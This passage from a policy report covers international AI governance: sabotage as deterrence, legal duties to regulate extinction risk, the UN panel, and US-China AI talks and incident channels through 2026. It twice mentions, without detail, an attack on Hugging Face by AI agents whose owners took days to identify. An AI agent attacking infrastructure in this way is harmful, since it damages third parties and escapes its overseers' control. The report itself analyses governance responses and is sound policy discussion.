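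Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to reduce these dangers, such as making clear which actions would provoke which responses and building data centres away from cities. Agreed red lines and better information about rivals would help most, and these are much of what a treaty provides. MIRI's draft allows similar attacks as a last resort, but only after states have defined a breach and had a chance to inspect. Sabotage is therefore more plausible as a penalty for breaking an agreement than as a replacement for one. It also does nothing about a danger that arises below the level that would alarm a rival, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

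### Whether states already have a duty to act

Some lawyers think international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even without a new treaty and even though nobody can say how likely extinction is. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) base this obligation on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. Under the precautionary principle, states should not put off preventing serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. Druzin et al. argue that this has become a general principle of international law and that it covers threats to human existence as well as to the environment. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create.

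The second step has some support in the courts. In the *Urgenda* case of 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25%. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies.

The first step is more open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. In a 1998 case about hormones in beef, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization declined to decide whether the principle was a general principle of law. The principle also does not specify how strict a rule must be. An American official could claim that staying ahead of China is the best way to protect American lives, and a Chinese official could claim that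 staying ahead of the United States is the best way to protect Chinese lives.

Enforcement is weakest where the leading developers are. China has signed the main treaty on civil and political rights but never ratified it, and neither China nor the United States accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The duty may matter more in Europe, where people can take their governments to court over the right to life. ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, is Dutch, so a European ruling about AI could have effects well beyond Europe, though no court has yet come close to such a ruling.

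### Where diplomacy stands

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the only binding international treaty devoted to AI risks in general. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not address extinction.

The United Nations has the widest membership but has set no limits on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is meant to summarise evidence without recommending policies. It could still help governments agree on a threshold for stopping, since they are more likely to agree if they accept the same account of the danger. The United States opposed the panel's appointment in February 2026. Democracies have not agreed on limits among themselves either. According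 to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, the G7 leaders' discussions of AI in 2026 centred on child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

Talks between Washington and Beijing started badly. At the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American president.

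The US and Chinese governments tried again in 2026. China wanted technical talks this time, while Bessent hoped to keep powerful models from reaching non-state groups, according to Quartz (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two countries announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that they also agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces, and that the summit brought no major breakthrough. The two governments' statements about AI are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

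The incident channel could help in a case like the Hugging Face attack, when it took days to find out whose agents were responsible. A Chinese company attacked in the same way might suspect the American government, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Sending a warning also means admitting that something has gone wrong.

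Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on the two countries' talks about safety at sea. Those talks have continued since 1998, except for a break in 2022, when China cancelled them after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. If either side can cancel the AI meetings in protest, they may stop just when both countries need them. IFP, an American think tank, has more ambitious plans for the dialogue, which it would use to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare methods of verification. This work would help a future treaty more than a hotline would, because the methods will take years to build.

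Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This comes close to Amodei's second level, but exchanging methods would not commit either side to using them. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

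The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced an understanding about military AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and at another that they should be involved in major operations. The difference matters because automated defences already fire at incoming missiles faster than a person could decide to. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

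Trump and Xi still disagree about limits on AI itself. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation and for keeping the technology under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). China has held broadly this position for some time, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation with headquarters in Shanghai. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

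As long as Trump refuses joint rules, Xi can call for them without saying what China would give up, and nobody can tell whether China would accept inspectors in its data centres. The United States could test this at little risk by offering a specific, mutual and verifiable limit, which would bind it only if China also accepted. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce.
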